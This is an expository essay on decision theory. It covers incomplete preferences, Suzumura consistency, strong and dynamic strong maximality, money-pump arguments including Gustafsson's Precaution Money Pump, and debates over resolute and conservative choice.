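Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that Suzumura consistency is the right condition for incomplete preferences. If rationality does not require an agent to compare every pair of options, he sees no reason why its preferences over some pairs should force it to compare another. In his example, a teacher knows only the range in which each pupil's scores fall.

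| Pupil | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher treats one pupil as better than another at a subject only if their ranges in that subject do not overlap. The teacher ranks Ann above Bob because she is better at maths and their English ranges overlap. The teacher ranks Bob and Carol equally because each is better at one subject. The teacher does not rank Ann against Carol, since their ranges overlap in both subjects. Transitivity would require the teacher to rank Ann above Carol. Bradley thinks the teacher may do so but does not have to.

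The equal ranking of Bob and Carol is questionable. Suppose Carol's maths range rises by 11 points, to 86–96. The teacher would rank the improved Carol above the original, but still equally with Bob, because each would still be better at one subject. If the teacher had been indifferent between Bob and the original Carol, the improved Carol should now rank above Bob. The teacher therefore seems to have a gap between Bob and Carol. If so, the ranking is already transitive, and the example gives no reason to weaken the requirement.

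Suzumura consistency is also attractive because, as Bradley notes, an agent's preferences satisfy it exactly when some complete and transitive ranking preserves all of them, including the indifferences. Such a ranking fills any gaps in the preferences. An agent with a gap between an apple and an orange could fill it in either direction, as in Rabinowicz's picture of someone undecided between complete rankings. No complete and transitive ranking can preserve all of Mr. S.'s preferences.

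### Strong maximality

Without transitivity, ordinary maximality can separate options that the agent considers equally good. Suppose, setting the fruit aside for a moment, that

A ∼ B, C ≻ B and A ∥ C.

When A, B and C are all available, maximality rules out B because the agent prefers C to B, but it permits choosing either A or C. Bradley objects that if the agent is indifferent between A and B, the rule should permit both or neither.

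His alternative, strong maximality, eliminates options in steps:

1. Remove every option to which the agent strictly prefers another available option.
2. Remove any remaining option if the agent is indifferent between it and one already removed.
3. Repeat the second step until there is nothing more to remove.

In the example, the first step removes B and the second removes A, so the agent must choose C. In other words, an option is strongly maximal if no chain of indifferences among the available options connects it to one that the agent likes less than another available option.

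Bradley anticipates the complaint that this brings back transitive indifference. He offers the step-by-step version partly to answer it, since an agent can follow the steps without first sorting its options into classes of equals. But both versions give the same results. Oddly, the agent may choose A when the only alternative is B or when the only alternative is C, but not when both are available. Adding B to a choice between A and C therefore rules out A, even though B itself is not a permitted choice.

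Bradley proves that strong maximality leaves at least one option in every finite set if and only if the agent's preferences are Suzumura consistent. Otherwise it can remove every option, as when the agent prefers C to B but is indifferent between B and A and between A and C. The rule first removes B because the agent prefers C. It then removes A because the agent is indifferent between A and B, and finally C because the agent is indifferent between C and A. Ordinary maximality would still allow A and C.

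When preferences are transitive, strong maximality gives the same results as ordinary maximality. If a chain of indifferences connects X to Z, the agent is indifferent between X and Z. If it prefers some option to Z, it therefore also prefers that option to X, and the first step removes both X and Z. This applies to the apple and orange trees, where the preferences are transitive.

Bradley also shows that removing options never makes a permitted option impermissible but can make a forbidden one permissible. This is how A− becomes permissible in the souring tree once A is gone. Bradley sees nothing wrong with such a change in a single choice. But in a series of choices, an agent that considers only its current options no longer has a reason to avoid A−.

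### Dynamic strong maximality

DSM gives the agent such a reason by comparing how its remaining plans fared earlier. Let S(n) be the set of plans that are strongly maximal among those available at node n. The agent may follow a plan p at n if and only if:

- (a) p is in S(n); and
- (b) no other plan in S(n) was more choiceworthy earlier. That is, there is no plan q in S(n) and earlier node m such that q was in S(m) and p was not.

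The summary of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* describes clause (b) as excluding plans that another acceptable plan previously dominated. The clause excludes A− because B was acceptable at the start and A− was not. "Previously dominated" cannot mean only that the agent used to prefer the other plan. With fixed preferences and no chance nodes, the agent would still prefer that plan now, so clause (a) would already have excluded the worse one. Clause (b) would then exclude nothing further, and the agent could still buy back its apple, since it never preferred B to A−.

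In trees without chance nodes, DSM can be put more simply as a requirement to follow one of the plans that have been acceptable for longest. This is because losing options never makes an acceptable plan unacceptable, so an acceptable plan stays acceptable for as long as it is available. In the souring tree, B has been acceptable from the start, while A− becomes acceptable only after the swap.

At least one plan always meets this standard, even after a mistake. Suppose the agent could have taken A or B but instead moved on to a choice between A− and B−. Thornley's policy forbids both, since the agent has turned down a better version of each. Under DSM, A− and B− became acceptable at the same node, so the agent may take either.

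*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* calls clause (b) a partial tie-breaking rule. The clause only narrows down the plans that clause (a) allows, so it never makes the agent act against a preference. The article also proves general results about agents that follow DSM. The philosophy research directory PhilPeople lists a follow-up by Petersen, *Dynamic choice without the completeness axiom*, which characterises the most permissive rule of a certain kind for agents whose preferences are incomplete but transitive.

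### The rules in the same trees

In the Precaution Money Pump, DSM leads the agent through the four offers as follows.

| Offer | Outcomes still available | Strongly maximal outcomes | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A−, A−−, B, B−, A | A, B | Go on |
| Second | A−−, B, B−, A | A, B | Go on |
| Third | B, B−, A | A, B | Take the orange or go on |
| Fourth | B−, A | A, B− | Keep the apple |

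At the first two offers, clause (a) alone stops the agent from paying, because the agent prefers A to both A− and A−−. At the third offer, the agent may aim for either fruit. Clause (b) matters only at the fourth offer, where A has been acceptable since the start and B− has only just become acceptable. The agent therefore ends up with the apple or the orange and pays for neither.

A DSM agent doesn't need to take precautions at the third offer, because it won't pay for an orange at the fourth. If it tosses a coin at the third offer, it gets the apple half the time and the orange the other half.

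The next table gives the possible final outcomes under each rule. The column for Thornley's policy covers an agent that also uses backward induction, whatever it predicts about its later choices.

| Tree | Thornley's policy as worded | Caprice | DSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-souring | A or B | A or B | A or B |
| Single-sweetening | A, B or A+ | B or A+ | B or A+ |
| Dual-souring | A or B | A or B | A or B |
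| Precaution Money Pump | A, A− or B | A or B | A or B |
| Elga's two bets | Either bet or both | Either bet or both | Either bet or both |

In the sweetening tree, DSM requires the swap because A is not strongly maximal when A+ is available. At the second node, B and A+ are both acceptable, as they were at the start, so the agent may choose either. The agent must not settle for A when it could get A+, but ending up with B is not a mistake because it does not prefer A+ to B.

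Caprice and DSM agree in every row because the preferences are transitive and there are no chance nodes. Under these conditions, both rules allow an outcome exactly when the agent preferred no other outcome to it at the start. Without chance nodes, the rules can differ only if preferences are intransitive. Thornley's version of Caprice does not cover such cases, because it bases preferences on agreement between utility functions, and these preferences are always transitive. If every function ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, then every function also ranks X at least as high as Z. If we restated Caprice directly in terms of preferences, it would allow both A and C in Bradley's three-option example, while DSM would allow only C.

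### What the agent has to remember

To follow Thornley's policy, an agent has to remember some of the options it has turned down, but not all of them. If it has turned down both A and A−, it can forget A−, because it prefers A to everything it prefers A− to. By the fourth offer of the Precaution Money Pump, it has turned down A−, A−− and B. It needs to remember only A− and B, and remembering B stops it from paying for the orange. Caprice also requires the agent to know which options it can still get, because those options are the reason Caprice forbids paying at the first offer.

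An agent that has followed DSM from the start can continue to do so with only a list of the plans that were acceptable initially. In the Precaution Money Pump, the list contains the plans that lead to A and B. At each node, the agent follows any plan on the list that is still available. If it has made a mistake and none of the listed plans is available, it also needs to know which of its remaining plans became acceptable first. Instead of storing lists, it could remember the original tree and recompute them.

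An agent whose choice rule takes account of the options it has given up does not have to remember which plan it meant to follow. Suppose the agent refuses the first offer, intending to take the orange at the third. At that point, it may change its mind and keep its apple. A resolute agent that had settled on the orange would have to remember that decision and carry it out.

Forgetting can be costly in the souring tree. Suppose a DSM agent tosses a coin whenever the rule leaves it a choice, and has a probability f of forgetting, after the swap, that it ever had the apple. It swaps with probability 1/2. If it has forgotten, it sees only the orange and the apple less a dollar, and buys the apple with probability 1/2. Its chance of taking the loss is therefore

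1/2 × f × 1/2 = f/4.

An agent that always forgets takes the loss a quarter of the time, like the naive agent, but the loss never happens if the agent always remembers. In the Precaution Money Pump, an agent that forgets everything between offers still refuses to pay for its own apple at the first two offers, because it can see that A is available. Its only possible mistake is paying for an orange at the fourth offer.

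The need for memory also means that two agents with the same preferences and the same remaining options may have to choose differently. Someone who started with the orange is allowed to buy the apple for a dollar, but someone who gave up the apple to get the orange is not. This conflicts with decision-tree separability, which implies that the same choices are rational for both.

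## What the unexploitability theorems prove

An agent that follows DSM gets through the souring trees, the sweetening tree and the Precaution Money Pump without paying for anything it could have had for free. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* goes beyond single trees and proves six general propositions that apply to agents whose preferences are Suzumura consistent, whether or not those preferences are complete or transitive.

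| Proposition | How the agent chooses | Trees covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Myopically, by strong maximality | No chance nodes | No forcing pump works |
| 2 | Naively, by DSM | No chance nodes | The agent's standards for plans stay the same over time, and it avoids sure losses and missed sure gains |
| 3 | Naively, by DSM | Chance nodes whose probabilities do not depend on later plans | The agent's standards for plans stay the same over time |
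| 4 | By backward induction with strong maximality and splitting | No chance nodes | The agent can miss a sure gain |
| 5 | By backward induction with DSM and splitting | No chance nodes | The agent avoids sure losses and missed sure gains |
| 6 | By backward induction with DSM | Chance nodes of any kind | The agent's standards for plans stay the same over time |

An opportunistic agent never accepts a sure loss, forced or not, so it is unexploitable. It is therefore enough to prove that an agent is opportunistic to show that it is invulnerable. Proposition 1 does not address opportunism.

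### Trees without chance nodes

Proposition 1 holds because a pump is forcing only if the rule permits a single option at every step. When there are two options, the agent must strictly prefer the one it takes. Suppose such a pump led from A to A−. The agent would strictly prefer each thing it took to the one before, forming a chain of strict preferences from A up to A−. But it also prefers A to A−, which completes a cycle.

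With three options, strong maximality can also require an agent to swap what it holds for something it does not prefer. If A ∼ B, C ≻ B and A ∥ C, an agent that holds A and may swap it for B or C must take C. But C ≻ B ∼ A, so a chain of weak preferences, including a strict one, links C to A. A pump made of such moves would therefore complete a cycle that Suzumura consistency forbids.

The proof assumes no foresight, but it does not cover steps at which the agent has a choice. The agent that tosses a coin at each offer satisfies Proposition 1 and still pays for its own apple a quarter of the time. The economist Walter Bossert describes Suzumura consistency as exactly what an agent needs to avoid a money pump. This is true of an agent that accepts only things it finds at least as good as what it has, because such an agent never trades across a preference gap. An agent that trades across gaps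 needs a further rule.

Proposition 2 gives a naive agent such a rule. The agent uses DSM to choose a plan again at every node. If it has followed DSM so far, a plan is permitted at one node exactly when the rest of the plan is permitted at the next.

- Suppose a plan is permitted now. Losing other options cannot make it unacceptable, so it will still be strongly maximal at the next node. Nor can some other plan there have been acceptable earlier than it was, because that plan would also be acceptable now and DSM would already have excluded the first one.
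- Suppose a plan is permitted at the next node but was not permitted before. The agent reached that node by following a permitted plan, which is still available and still acceptable. That plan was acceptable at a time when the other was not, so DSM excludes the other, contrary to the supposition.

So the agent can reach every outcome that was strongly maximal at the start, and no others. Since no available outcome is strictly preferred to a strongly maximal one, the agent is opportunistic. If its preferences are transitive, no more permissive rule could avoid every sure loss, because any further outcome would be one the agent likes less than something it could have had.

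*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* calls the result unsurprising in trees without chance nodes, since DSM excludes plans that were unacceptable earlier and the agent therefore never follows one. The proof also shows that the rule always leaves the agent an option and never requires it to act against a strict preference.

### Adding chance nodes

Proposition 3 extends the result to trees with chance nodes, under three assumptions:

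- **Material Planning.** A plan says what to do after each possible event, and its value is the average value of what follows, weighted by probability. An agent with gaps has several utility functions. It weakly prefers one plan to another if the first has at least as high an average on every function.
- **Preference Stability.** The agent ranks the ways of continuing from a node in the same way before it gets there and once it arrives. Ulysses violates this, because the song makes him want to stay on the island.
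- **Plan-Independent Probabilities.** How likely an event is does not depend on what the agent plans to do after it.

Suppose two plans, p and q, differ only in what they prescribe after an event e. Write V for the value of a plan on one of the agent's utility functions, and pₑ and qₑ for what the plans prescribe after e. Then

V(p) − V(q) = P(e) × [V(pₑ) − V(qₑ)].

If e has a positive probability, p is better than q on a given function exactly when pₑ is better than qₑ. So any strict preference or gap between the two continuations also holds between the plans. The agent therefore has no new reason to abandon an acceptable plan when e happens.

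This step fails if the probability of e depends on the plan. Imagine a lender that is good at guessing what borrowers intend. It lends $100 with probability 0.9 to an agent that plans to repay, and with probability 0.1 to one that plans to default. The agent can use the loan to make $50, so it will end up with $50 if it borrows and repays, or $150 if it borrows and defaults. The two plans are worth

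0.9 × 50 = 45 and 0.1 × 150 = 15

dollars. At the start, a naive agent therefore plans to repay. Once it has the loan, it compares $50 with $150 and defaults. This agent cares only about money and has complete preferences, so its change of mind has nothing to do with gaps.

Even when probabilities do not depend on plans, the agent has to treat a plan as covering every outcome of a chance event. Suppose someone will toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, the agent will choose between an apple (A) and an orange less a dollar (B−). If it lands tails, the agent will choose between an orange (B) and an apple less a dollar (A−). The agent is undecided between two rankings, one on which an orange is worth $2 more than an apple and one on which it is worth $2 less. Counting an apple as zero, its four plans have these expected values:

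| On heads | On tails | If the orange is worth $2 more | If the orange is worth $2 less |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 1 | −1 |
| A | A− | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| B− | B | 1.50 | −2.50 |
| B− | A− | 0 | −2 |

Paying a dollar on both heads and tails is worse on both rankings than never paying, since each of these plans gives the agent an even chance of either fruit. DSM therefore excludes always paying. It permits the other three plans, none of which is worse than another on both rankings.

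Suppose the agent waits to see how the coin lands before settling on a permitted plan. If the coin lands heads, it may follow the plan that takes B−, and if tails, the plan that takes A−. Either way, it follows a plan that DSM permitted from the start. But an agent disposed to choose this way is certain to pay a dollar, and its chances of getting an apple or an orange are the same as if it never paid.

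The agent can avoid this by choosing one permitted plan before the toss and keeping to it. In trees without chance nodes, a DSM agent could safely forget its plan as long as it remembered the options it had given up, but here remembering those options is not enough.

### Backward induction and splitting

According to Proposition 4, an agent that uses backward induction with strong maximality is not always opportunistic, even if it uses splitting where it will later have no preference between its options.

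A tree with three outcomes is enough to show how this can happen. A tenant prefers flat A to flat B, and flat B to flat C, but has not managed to compare A with C:

A ≻ B ≻ C and A ∥ C.

These preferences are Suzumura consistent but not transitive. The tenant can take C today, or turn it down and choose between A and B tomorrow.

1. Tomorrow the tenant would take A, because they prefer it to B.
2. Today's choice is therefore in effect between A and C.
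3. The tenant has a gap between A and C, so strong maximality permits both.

The tenant may therefore take C, even though they prefer B to C and could have had B by waiting a day. Splitting does not help, because the tenant has a strict preference at the second node and there is only one way to solve that node.

The tenant would have passed over B only for A, a flat they like even more. So even if B was never a real possibility, that is hardly a defence of taking C.

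If the tenant had compared all three flats at the start, strong maximality would have removed B because of A, and C because of B, leaving only A. Backward induction removes B first, so when the tenant considers C, the only flat they prefer to C is no longer in the comparison. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* attributes the failure to these local comparisons and to strong maximality's violation of Set Expansion, which requires that if a rule permits two options in a set and still permits one of them when the set is enlarged, it must still permit the other. Strong maximality permits both A and C when they are the only options, but permits only A once B is added.

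Ordinary maximality has the same problem in this tree, since it also permits either A or C when those are the only options, but only A when all three are available. In a talk at Oxford, Petersen (2024) stated the more general result that maximality and backward induction do not guarantee dynamic consistency, even if an agent's incomplete preferences contain no cycles.

If the tenant's preferences were transitive, they would prefer A to C and would wait. More generally, splitting is safe for agents with transitive preferences in finite trees without chance nodes, provided they carry out their plans. Suppose the agent prefers some available outcome to X. By transitivity, the agent also prefers some maximal outcome, M, to X. No option at any node is preferred to M, so splitting produces M as one of its solutions. The agent then rejects X in favor of M when comparing the solutions. Anyone who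 thinks that rational preferences must be transitive therefore has less reason to worry about Proposition 4.

Proposition 5 shows that if the agent uses DSM, backward induction does not rule out any of the plans that were strongly maximal at the start, and the agent ends up with the outcome of one of them. At any node, DSM compares each plan with every plan available there, including those the agent would later reject. The tenant cannot take C today, because DSM still rules it out by comparison with B, even though the tenant would not choose B tomorrow. A plan that is acceptable at the start remains acceptable at every later node on its path, so the agent never has a positive reason to abandon it.

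Proposition 6 applies the same method to trees with chance nodes. It still assumes Material Planning and Preference Stability but drops Plan-Independent Probabilities. The article's example of a problem it covers is Brian Skyrms and Gerard Rothfus's Sequential Transparent Newcomb, in which the probability of an event depends on what the agent plans to do after it.

The lender creates the same kind of problem. An agent that uses backward induction foresees that it would default if it received the loan, so it rules out the plan to repay. It then plans to default and sticks to that plan. Its choices are consistent over time, but its plan is worth $15, whereas the plan to repay was worth $45.

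This is consistent with Proposition 6, which guarantees only the best of the plans that the agent would actually carry out. An agent with complete preferences that used backward induction would make the same choice, so gaps in the agent's preferences do not cause the lower expected payoff. A resolute agent, which would repay because that was its plan, could get the full $45.

### How far the results reach

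The propositions cover trees with finitely many plans. In Gustafsson's endless series of offers, an agent can always get more money by accepting one more offer, so every plan is worse than some other plan. Strong maximality therefore rules out every plan, and DSM permits none of them.

The trees can be any finite size, but as they grow, there are quickly too many plans to compare one by one. Suppose each round is a coin toss followed by a choice between two options. One round allows 4 plans, since the agent picks one of two options on heads and one of two on tails. Two rounds allow 64, three allow 16,384, and four allow more than a billion. The theorems specify which plans an agent may follow, but they don't show that it could find them in a reasonable time.

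They also assume that the agent knows which trees it might face. An agent may take an apple because it has never considered that an orange could later be exchanged for an apple and a dollar. It will then miss a gain, but so might an agent with complete preferences that was indifferent between an apple and an orange. Incomplete preferences are responsible only in some cases where they are also intransitive. If the tenant first thinks that the choice is between A and C, they may take C and then learn that they can exchange it for B. They end up with B at best, although they prefer A and could have had it. To exclude such cases, *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* requires transitivity for agents that discover new options.

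For simplicity, the results on chance nodes also assume that the agent has a single probability for each event. This restriction doesn't affect Elga's bettor, whose probability for rain is a range, because they learn nothing about the weather between the two bets. They choose among four fixed prospects, as in a tree without chance nodes. If they heard a forecast after the first bet, they would face a chance node with imprecise probabilities, which Propositions 3 and 6 do not cover.

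Each positive result shows that an agent that follows a certain rule will avoid certain losses. This refutes the claim that any agent with preference gaps must be exploitable. The results give no reason to expect that an agent with gaps will follow the rule, and the agents that toss coins or forget their earlier options do not. The results also do not show that following the rule is rational, so an opponent can accept every proof and still say that DSM takes account of things that should not affect a rational choice.

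The 2023 results also show only that one particular rule is enough to avoid exploitation. In a follow-up on the most permissive rule, Petersen examines how much freedom a rule can leave the agent. Petersen's website lists the paper as forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*.

### Why the Precaution Money Pump still forces a payment

Proposition 1 seems to contradict Gustafsson's claim that the Precaution Money Pump is forcing. The preferences in his pump are transitive and therefore Suzumura consistent. Proposition 1 implies that no forcing pump can work on a myopic agent with those preferences, but Gustafsson holds that a rational agent with them must pay a dollar for its own apple.

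Both results hold, because they assume different rules of choice. In Proposition 1, the agent has to take an option only if strong maximality permits no other. At the first offer in Gustafsson's pump, a myopic agent compares keeping its apple for free with paying a dollar for it, and refuses to pay. Gustafsson's agent looks ahead and also follows a rule of precaution. It pays because going on might lead to something worse than paying and, by its own reckoning, could not lead to anything better. Its preferences over the final outcomes require this payment only when combined with the rule of precaution.

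Foresight usually protects against money pumps, but the Precaution Money Pump shows that an agent that is safe without foresight may not be safe with it, depending on how the agent uses it. Proposition 1 is therefore a weak reply to Gustafsson, whose argument concerns agents that look ahead.

Proposition 5 is a better reply because its agent, like Gustafsson's, looks ahead. The two agents differ at the fourth offer, where DSM forbids paying a dollar for the orange but Gustafsson considers paying rationally permitted.

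This difference alone reverses what precaution recommends at the first offer, because refusing to pay can then lead only to a free apple or a free orange. So a defender of gaps can accept the rule of precaution, as long as they reject decision-tree separability and let the agent's earlier options count at the fourth offer.

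## Resolute choice and whether past plans should matter

A DSM agent has to take account of the free orange it passed up at the third offer to refuse to pay for one at the fourth. Decision-tree separability rules this out. The best-known critic of separability is the philosopher Edward McClennen, who developed the idea of resolute choice. A resolute agent follows a plan it has adopted even when it would choose differently without the plan.

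### McClennen and Gauthier

Verbeek (2007), in *Justifying Rational Choice*, illustrates resolute choice with an agent whose ranking depends on which options are available. The agent picks X from X, Y and Z, but picks Z over X when Y is unavailable. Today it ranks X first, Y second and Z last. It can take Y today, or wait and choose between X and Z tomorrow.

A naive agent waits in order to get X, and then takes Z. A sophisticated agent foresees this and takes Y. A resolute agent waits and takes X, as it planned. Each of them violates one of three conditions that McClennen formulated for choice over time:

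- Dynamic consistency: if a plan is acceptable now, the rest of it is still acceptable later. The naive agent violates this.
- Coincidence of forms: the agent aims for the same outcomes whether it picks a whole plan at once or makes its choices one by one. The sophisticated agent violates this, since it would pick X in a single choice among all three.
- Separability: continuing a plan is acceptable exactly when it would be acceptable as a brand-new plan. The resolute agent violates this.

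McClennen argued for giving up separability because resolute agents do better. A sophisticated agent that does not trust itself to carry out a plan will sometimes pay someone else to do it, when it could have saved the fee by acting for itself. In *The feasibility of resolute choice* (1990), a chapter of *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, he considers the objection that resolute plans are not feasible because people can make resolutions but cannot carry them out, so someone who sets out to be resolute will end up choosing afresh at each point.

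McClennen answered that a plan can change what the agent later wants. As Adrian Piper explains in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, the agent's earlier deliberation produces a rule that guides their later choices and shapes their preferences to fit it.

David Gauthier also defended resolute choice, but he thought an agent could rationally follow a plan while still preferring to abandon it, provided that following it leaves the agent better off than it could have expected without the plan. Such an agent repays the lender that usually detects an intention to default. It would prefer the $150 it could keep by defaulting, but the $50 it keeps by repaying is more than the $15 it could have expected if it had planned to default.

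This was part of a larger project about cooperation. McClennen's *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* describes Gauthier's earlier claim that it can be rational to be disposed to keep to a fair cooperative scheme instead of maximizing one's own utility. According to Hurley's review of *Rational Deliberation*, Gauthier had by the end of his career rejected as a dogma the idea that an action is rational only if it maximizes, and he judged ways of deliberating by how well they make things go overall.

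David Velleman objected that good results can justify choosing an action but not a principle of rational choice. If we choose a principle by its results, we treat it as another option, and we already need a principle of rational choice to choose among options. Verbeek accepts much of this and concludes that success is neither necessary nor sufficient to make a procedure rational. He also points out that money-pump arguments appeal to success, since they rely on the claim that preferences are irrational if they lead to losses. Anyone who uses Velleman's objection against resolute choice therefore needs to check that it doesn't also defeat their own argument for completeness.

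### Five ways to be resolute

Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of resolute choice and rejects them all as replies to money-pump arguments. Five of them could help even an agent with cyclic preferences. For example, Mr. S. again holds the full professorship, A, and expects to be offered A−, B and C in turn. He plans to decline all three and keep A for free. But he prefers C to A, so he will want to accept the last offer.

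On Gauthier's counter-preferential version, Mr. S. declines C although he prefers it. Gustafsson replies that a person's preferences should already reflect everything they care about, so it is irrational to act against them. This holds even though the plan has left Mr. S. better off than he would have been without it, because by the last offer the alternative to following the plan is C, which he prefers. *Advice for the Steady* (Thoma 2017) makes a similar point against people who defend resisting temptation in this way. They judge success by the agent's preferences, and their argument fails by that standard.

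In McClennen's version, the revision approach, Mr. S.'s preferences change when he adopts the plan, so that he wants A more than anything else on offer. Gustafsson thinks this supports the money-pump argument, because if Mr. S. has to change his preferences to escape, there was something wrong with them. Changing them is also an option that the original tree does not contain. If we add it, we can attach a penalty large enough that Mr. S. rejects it.

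Thoma is less critical of the original preferences. She argues that an agent might adjust its preferences temporarily, at the crucial moments, and otherwise keep its cyclic preferences. In her view, an agent has a reason to give them up only if it wants its dispositions to choose to be stable over time and across contexts.

A defender of gaps might say that people with gaps can harmlessly revise their preferences, because people often form a preference only when they face a choice. Gustafsson answers that someone who has not yet compared two options need not have a gap between them. He treats a preference as a disposition to rank the options in a certain way if one compared them, so a gap exists only if the comparison would leave neither option ranked at least as high as the other.

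On the constraint approach, adopting the plan makes Mr. S. unable to depart from it. This is hard to believe of ordinary plans, which people often break. If he has some way to bind himself to the plan, as Ulysses bound himself to the mast, that is again an extra option, and its drawbacks might be too great.

The second-order approach leaves Mr. S.'s preferences among the jobs unchanged and adds a higher-level preference for being steadfast. Gustafsson thinks if steadfastness matters to Mr. S. all things considered, it should appear in his overall preferences, which are the ones the axioms are about.

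The fine-grained approach treats how Mr. S. reached an outcome as part of that outcome. He may then prefer C to A but still prefer keeping A as planned to breaking his plan by taking C. Gustafsson says that it is irrational to care about this history for its own sake. Merely having once decided to keep A gives Mr. S. no reason to keep it now, and neither does a wish not to have been money-pumped.

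Gustafsson admits that he is restricting what people may rationally want, which a purely formal decision theory would not do. Someone who thinks decision theory is only about taking the best means to one's ends may reject this restriction. But without any restriction, one could describe the outcomes of any series of choices finely enough to make the series look rational.

Some facts about the past seem to matter. In an example from the economist Mark Machina, a mother has one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent about which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose. If Abigail wins the toss, the mother prefers to give her the treat. Gustafsson attributes this preference to a concern for fairness, which makes giving Benjamin the treat after he lost the toss a different outcome from giving it to him after he won. He sees no comparable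 value in refusing to pay for something because one could have had it for free earlier.

### Following a plan unless one prefers to leave it

On the sixth and much more modest version, the conservative approach, an agent follows its plan unless it prefers to depart from it. This does not help Mr. S., who does prefer to depart, but it could help an agent with a preference gap. In the single-souring tree, an agent that takes this approach and planned to keep the orange does not buy the apple back.

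In the Precaution Money Pump, the agent can plan to refuse everything and keep its apple. It prefers the apple to paying one or two dollars for it. When it is offered the orange for free, and then the orange for a dollar, it has no preference for either over the apple. It therefore follows its plan and pays nothing.

Gustafsson concedes that his argument for completeness fails if rationality requires the conservative approach, because paying for the orange at the fourth offer would then be irrational for an agent that had planned to keep its apple. He also concedes that the approach never requires the agent to choose against its preferences, so his objection to Gauthier's version does not apply.

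The conservative approach also avoids a dilemma about commitment. In *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, Andreou (2022) notes that commitment can seem redundant if one already prefers the option one is committed to, and irrational if one prefers something else. Andreou responds that people sometimes need to commit to options they disprefer, in order to cooperate with others or control themselves. But when an agent has a gap between keeping its apple and buying the orange, it prefers neither option to the other, so its plan can make a difference without opposing its preferences.

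The conservative rule protects an agent only if the agent starts with a good plan. Suppose an agent plans to pay a dollar for the orange at the fourth offer. At the third offer it may abandon the plan, because it prefers the free orange. But if it carelessly continues with the plan, the rule requires it to pay, since it does not prefer the apple to the orange less a dollar. So the agent also needs a rule for adopting plans, such as maximality, which would have excluded this plan at the start.

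The rule also doesn't constrain an agent that responds to each offer without a plan. That agent can buy back its own apple without violating the rule. This may not matter much to the argument for completeness, because the agent's preferences didn't prevent it from making a plan. DSM covers both cases, since it applies whether or not the agent has planned.

### Is the free orange a sunk cost?

Gustafsson's objection concerns the fourth offer, where the agent, having planned to keep its apple, considers paying a dollar for the orange instead. It never preferred the plan that ends with the apple to the plan that ends with the paid-for orange. It presumably rejected paying only because it could have had the orange for free, and that reason no longer applies. The free orange is a sunk cost, he argues, so departing from the plan is not irrational. If the agent does pay, going on at the third offer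 will look like a mistake, but a past mistake does not make the present choice irrational.

The usual complaint about sunk costs applies to people who let money they can't recover override a preference. For example, someone who has paid $50 for a theatre ticket finds the play dull and would rather go home, but stays because of the money, which is gone either way. The conservative agent, by contrast, does not override any preference. The agent's dollar isn't sunk either, since the agent still has it and can keep it.

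Gustafsson could reply that the agent has already taken the dollar into account, since it has no preference between the apple and the orange less a dollar. If a stranger with an apple finds a stall where an orange costs an apple and a dollar, the stranger may buy the orange or not. The agent at the fourth offer has the same apple and the same tastes, and faces the same price, so if the stranger's purchase is rational, the agent's should be too.

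One difference is that the agent can still end up with something worse than it could have had. If it buys the orange, it will have paid a dollar for something it could have had for free. If it keeps the apple, it will have passed up nothing that it prefers to the apple. The stranger never had the option of a free orange. The two sides disagree about whether this difference should matter, but an agent that takes it into account is not committing the sunk cost fallacy. The agent considers the past to avoid spending a dollar, and it gives up nothing it prefers by doing so.

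The agent's preferences do not settle the choice, so something else has to. Gustafsson's argument assumes that neither choice is irrational, which allows the agent to toss a coin or take whatever is on the left. Like a past plan, these methods have nothing to do with the merits of the fruit. It would be odd to accept a coin toss but object to following a plan, especially as the plan prevents a loss that the coin toss permits.

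This is a good defence of the agent that sticks to its plan, but Gustafsson claims only that departing from the plan is not irrational. Showing that an agent may reasonably use history to break ties does not show that ignoring history is a mistake.

### What could make departing irrational

Defenders of plans have offered several reasons why a person should not simply drop a plan. Michael Bratman, whose work on intention began much of this discussion, pointed to people's limited information and limited powers of thought. Verbeek notes that Bratman also thought indifference gives people a reason to plan. If two roads are equally good, settling on one lets you arrange other things around it. Reopening the question wastes effort and upsets those arrangements.

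This also explains why an agent with preference gaps would normally stick to its plan. The explanation applies less clearly to the fourth offer, where the agent is choosing between two fruits and has no further arrangements to protect. Reconsidering at that point takes almost no effort. Even when reconsidering is a waste of time, the resulting choice may be reasonable.

A second defence, which Andreou discusses, is to evaluate ways of deliberating instead of single actions. An agent that chooses afresh at each node of the single-souring tree can take the loss, whereas one that adopts a maximal plan and follows it never does. Defenders of Gauthier's version have to explain why an agent should follow a good procedure when the agent prefers to do something else. This is easier to explain for the conservative agent, which has no such preference. The argument still has a gap, because a procedure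 can be better without each departure from it being irrational. A single departure could be harmless, or the agent could even be indifferent to it at the time.

Ruth Chang's work on commitment suggests a different reason. She holds that when two options are on a par and the reasons for each run out, a person can put their will behind one of them, which gives them a new reason to choose it. Someone who commits to keeping the apple therefore has more reason to keep it at the fourth offer than they had at the start. But if the new reason makes them prefer the apple to the orange less a dollar, the commitment has closed that gap in their preferences, and their case falls under the revision approach. Gustafsson would say that this concedes his point. Chang could answer that they had no reason to close the gap before they committed themselves, and that committing to this apple leaves the other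 gaps in their preferences open.

Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman discuss long projects, such as writing a book. No single idle afternoon ruins the book, but enough of them will. They argue that a person can fail to pursue such a project rationally even though no single choice was irrational. Andreou similarly argues that what someone is doing at a given moment usually extends beyond that moment. On this view, the agent at the fourth offer is both exchanging an apple and a dollar for an orange and completing a roundabout purchase of something it turned down for free.

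Both ideas help to explain what is wrong with the whole series of choices. But the conservative approach requires the last choice to be irrational, and on Tenenbaum and Raffman's view it need not be. Their view counts against another of Gustafsson's premises, Rational Decomposition, on which an irrational series must contain an irrational choice. A critic who instead calls the last choice irrational has to reject only separability.

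### Requirement or permission

The conservative approach conflicts with separability only if it is a requirement of rationality. An agent can follow its plans because it likes to, or because it always has, without violating separability. Gustafsson traces the approach to Rabinowicz's work on splitting and finds it unclear whether Rabinowicz meant it as a requirement or only as something an agent can expect of itself.

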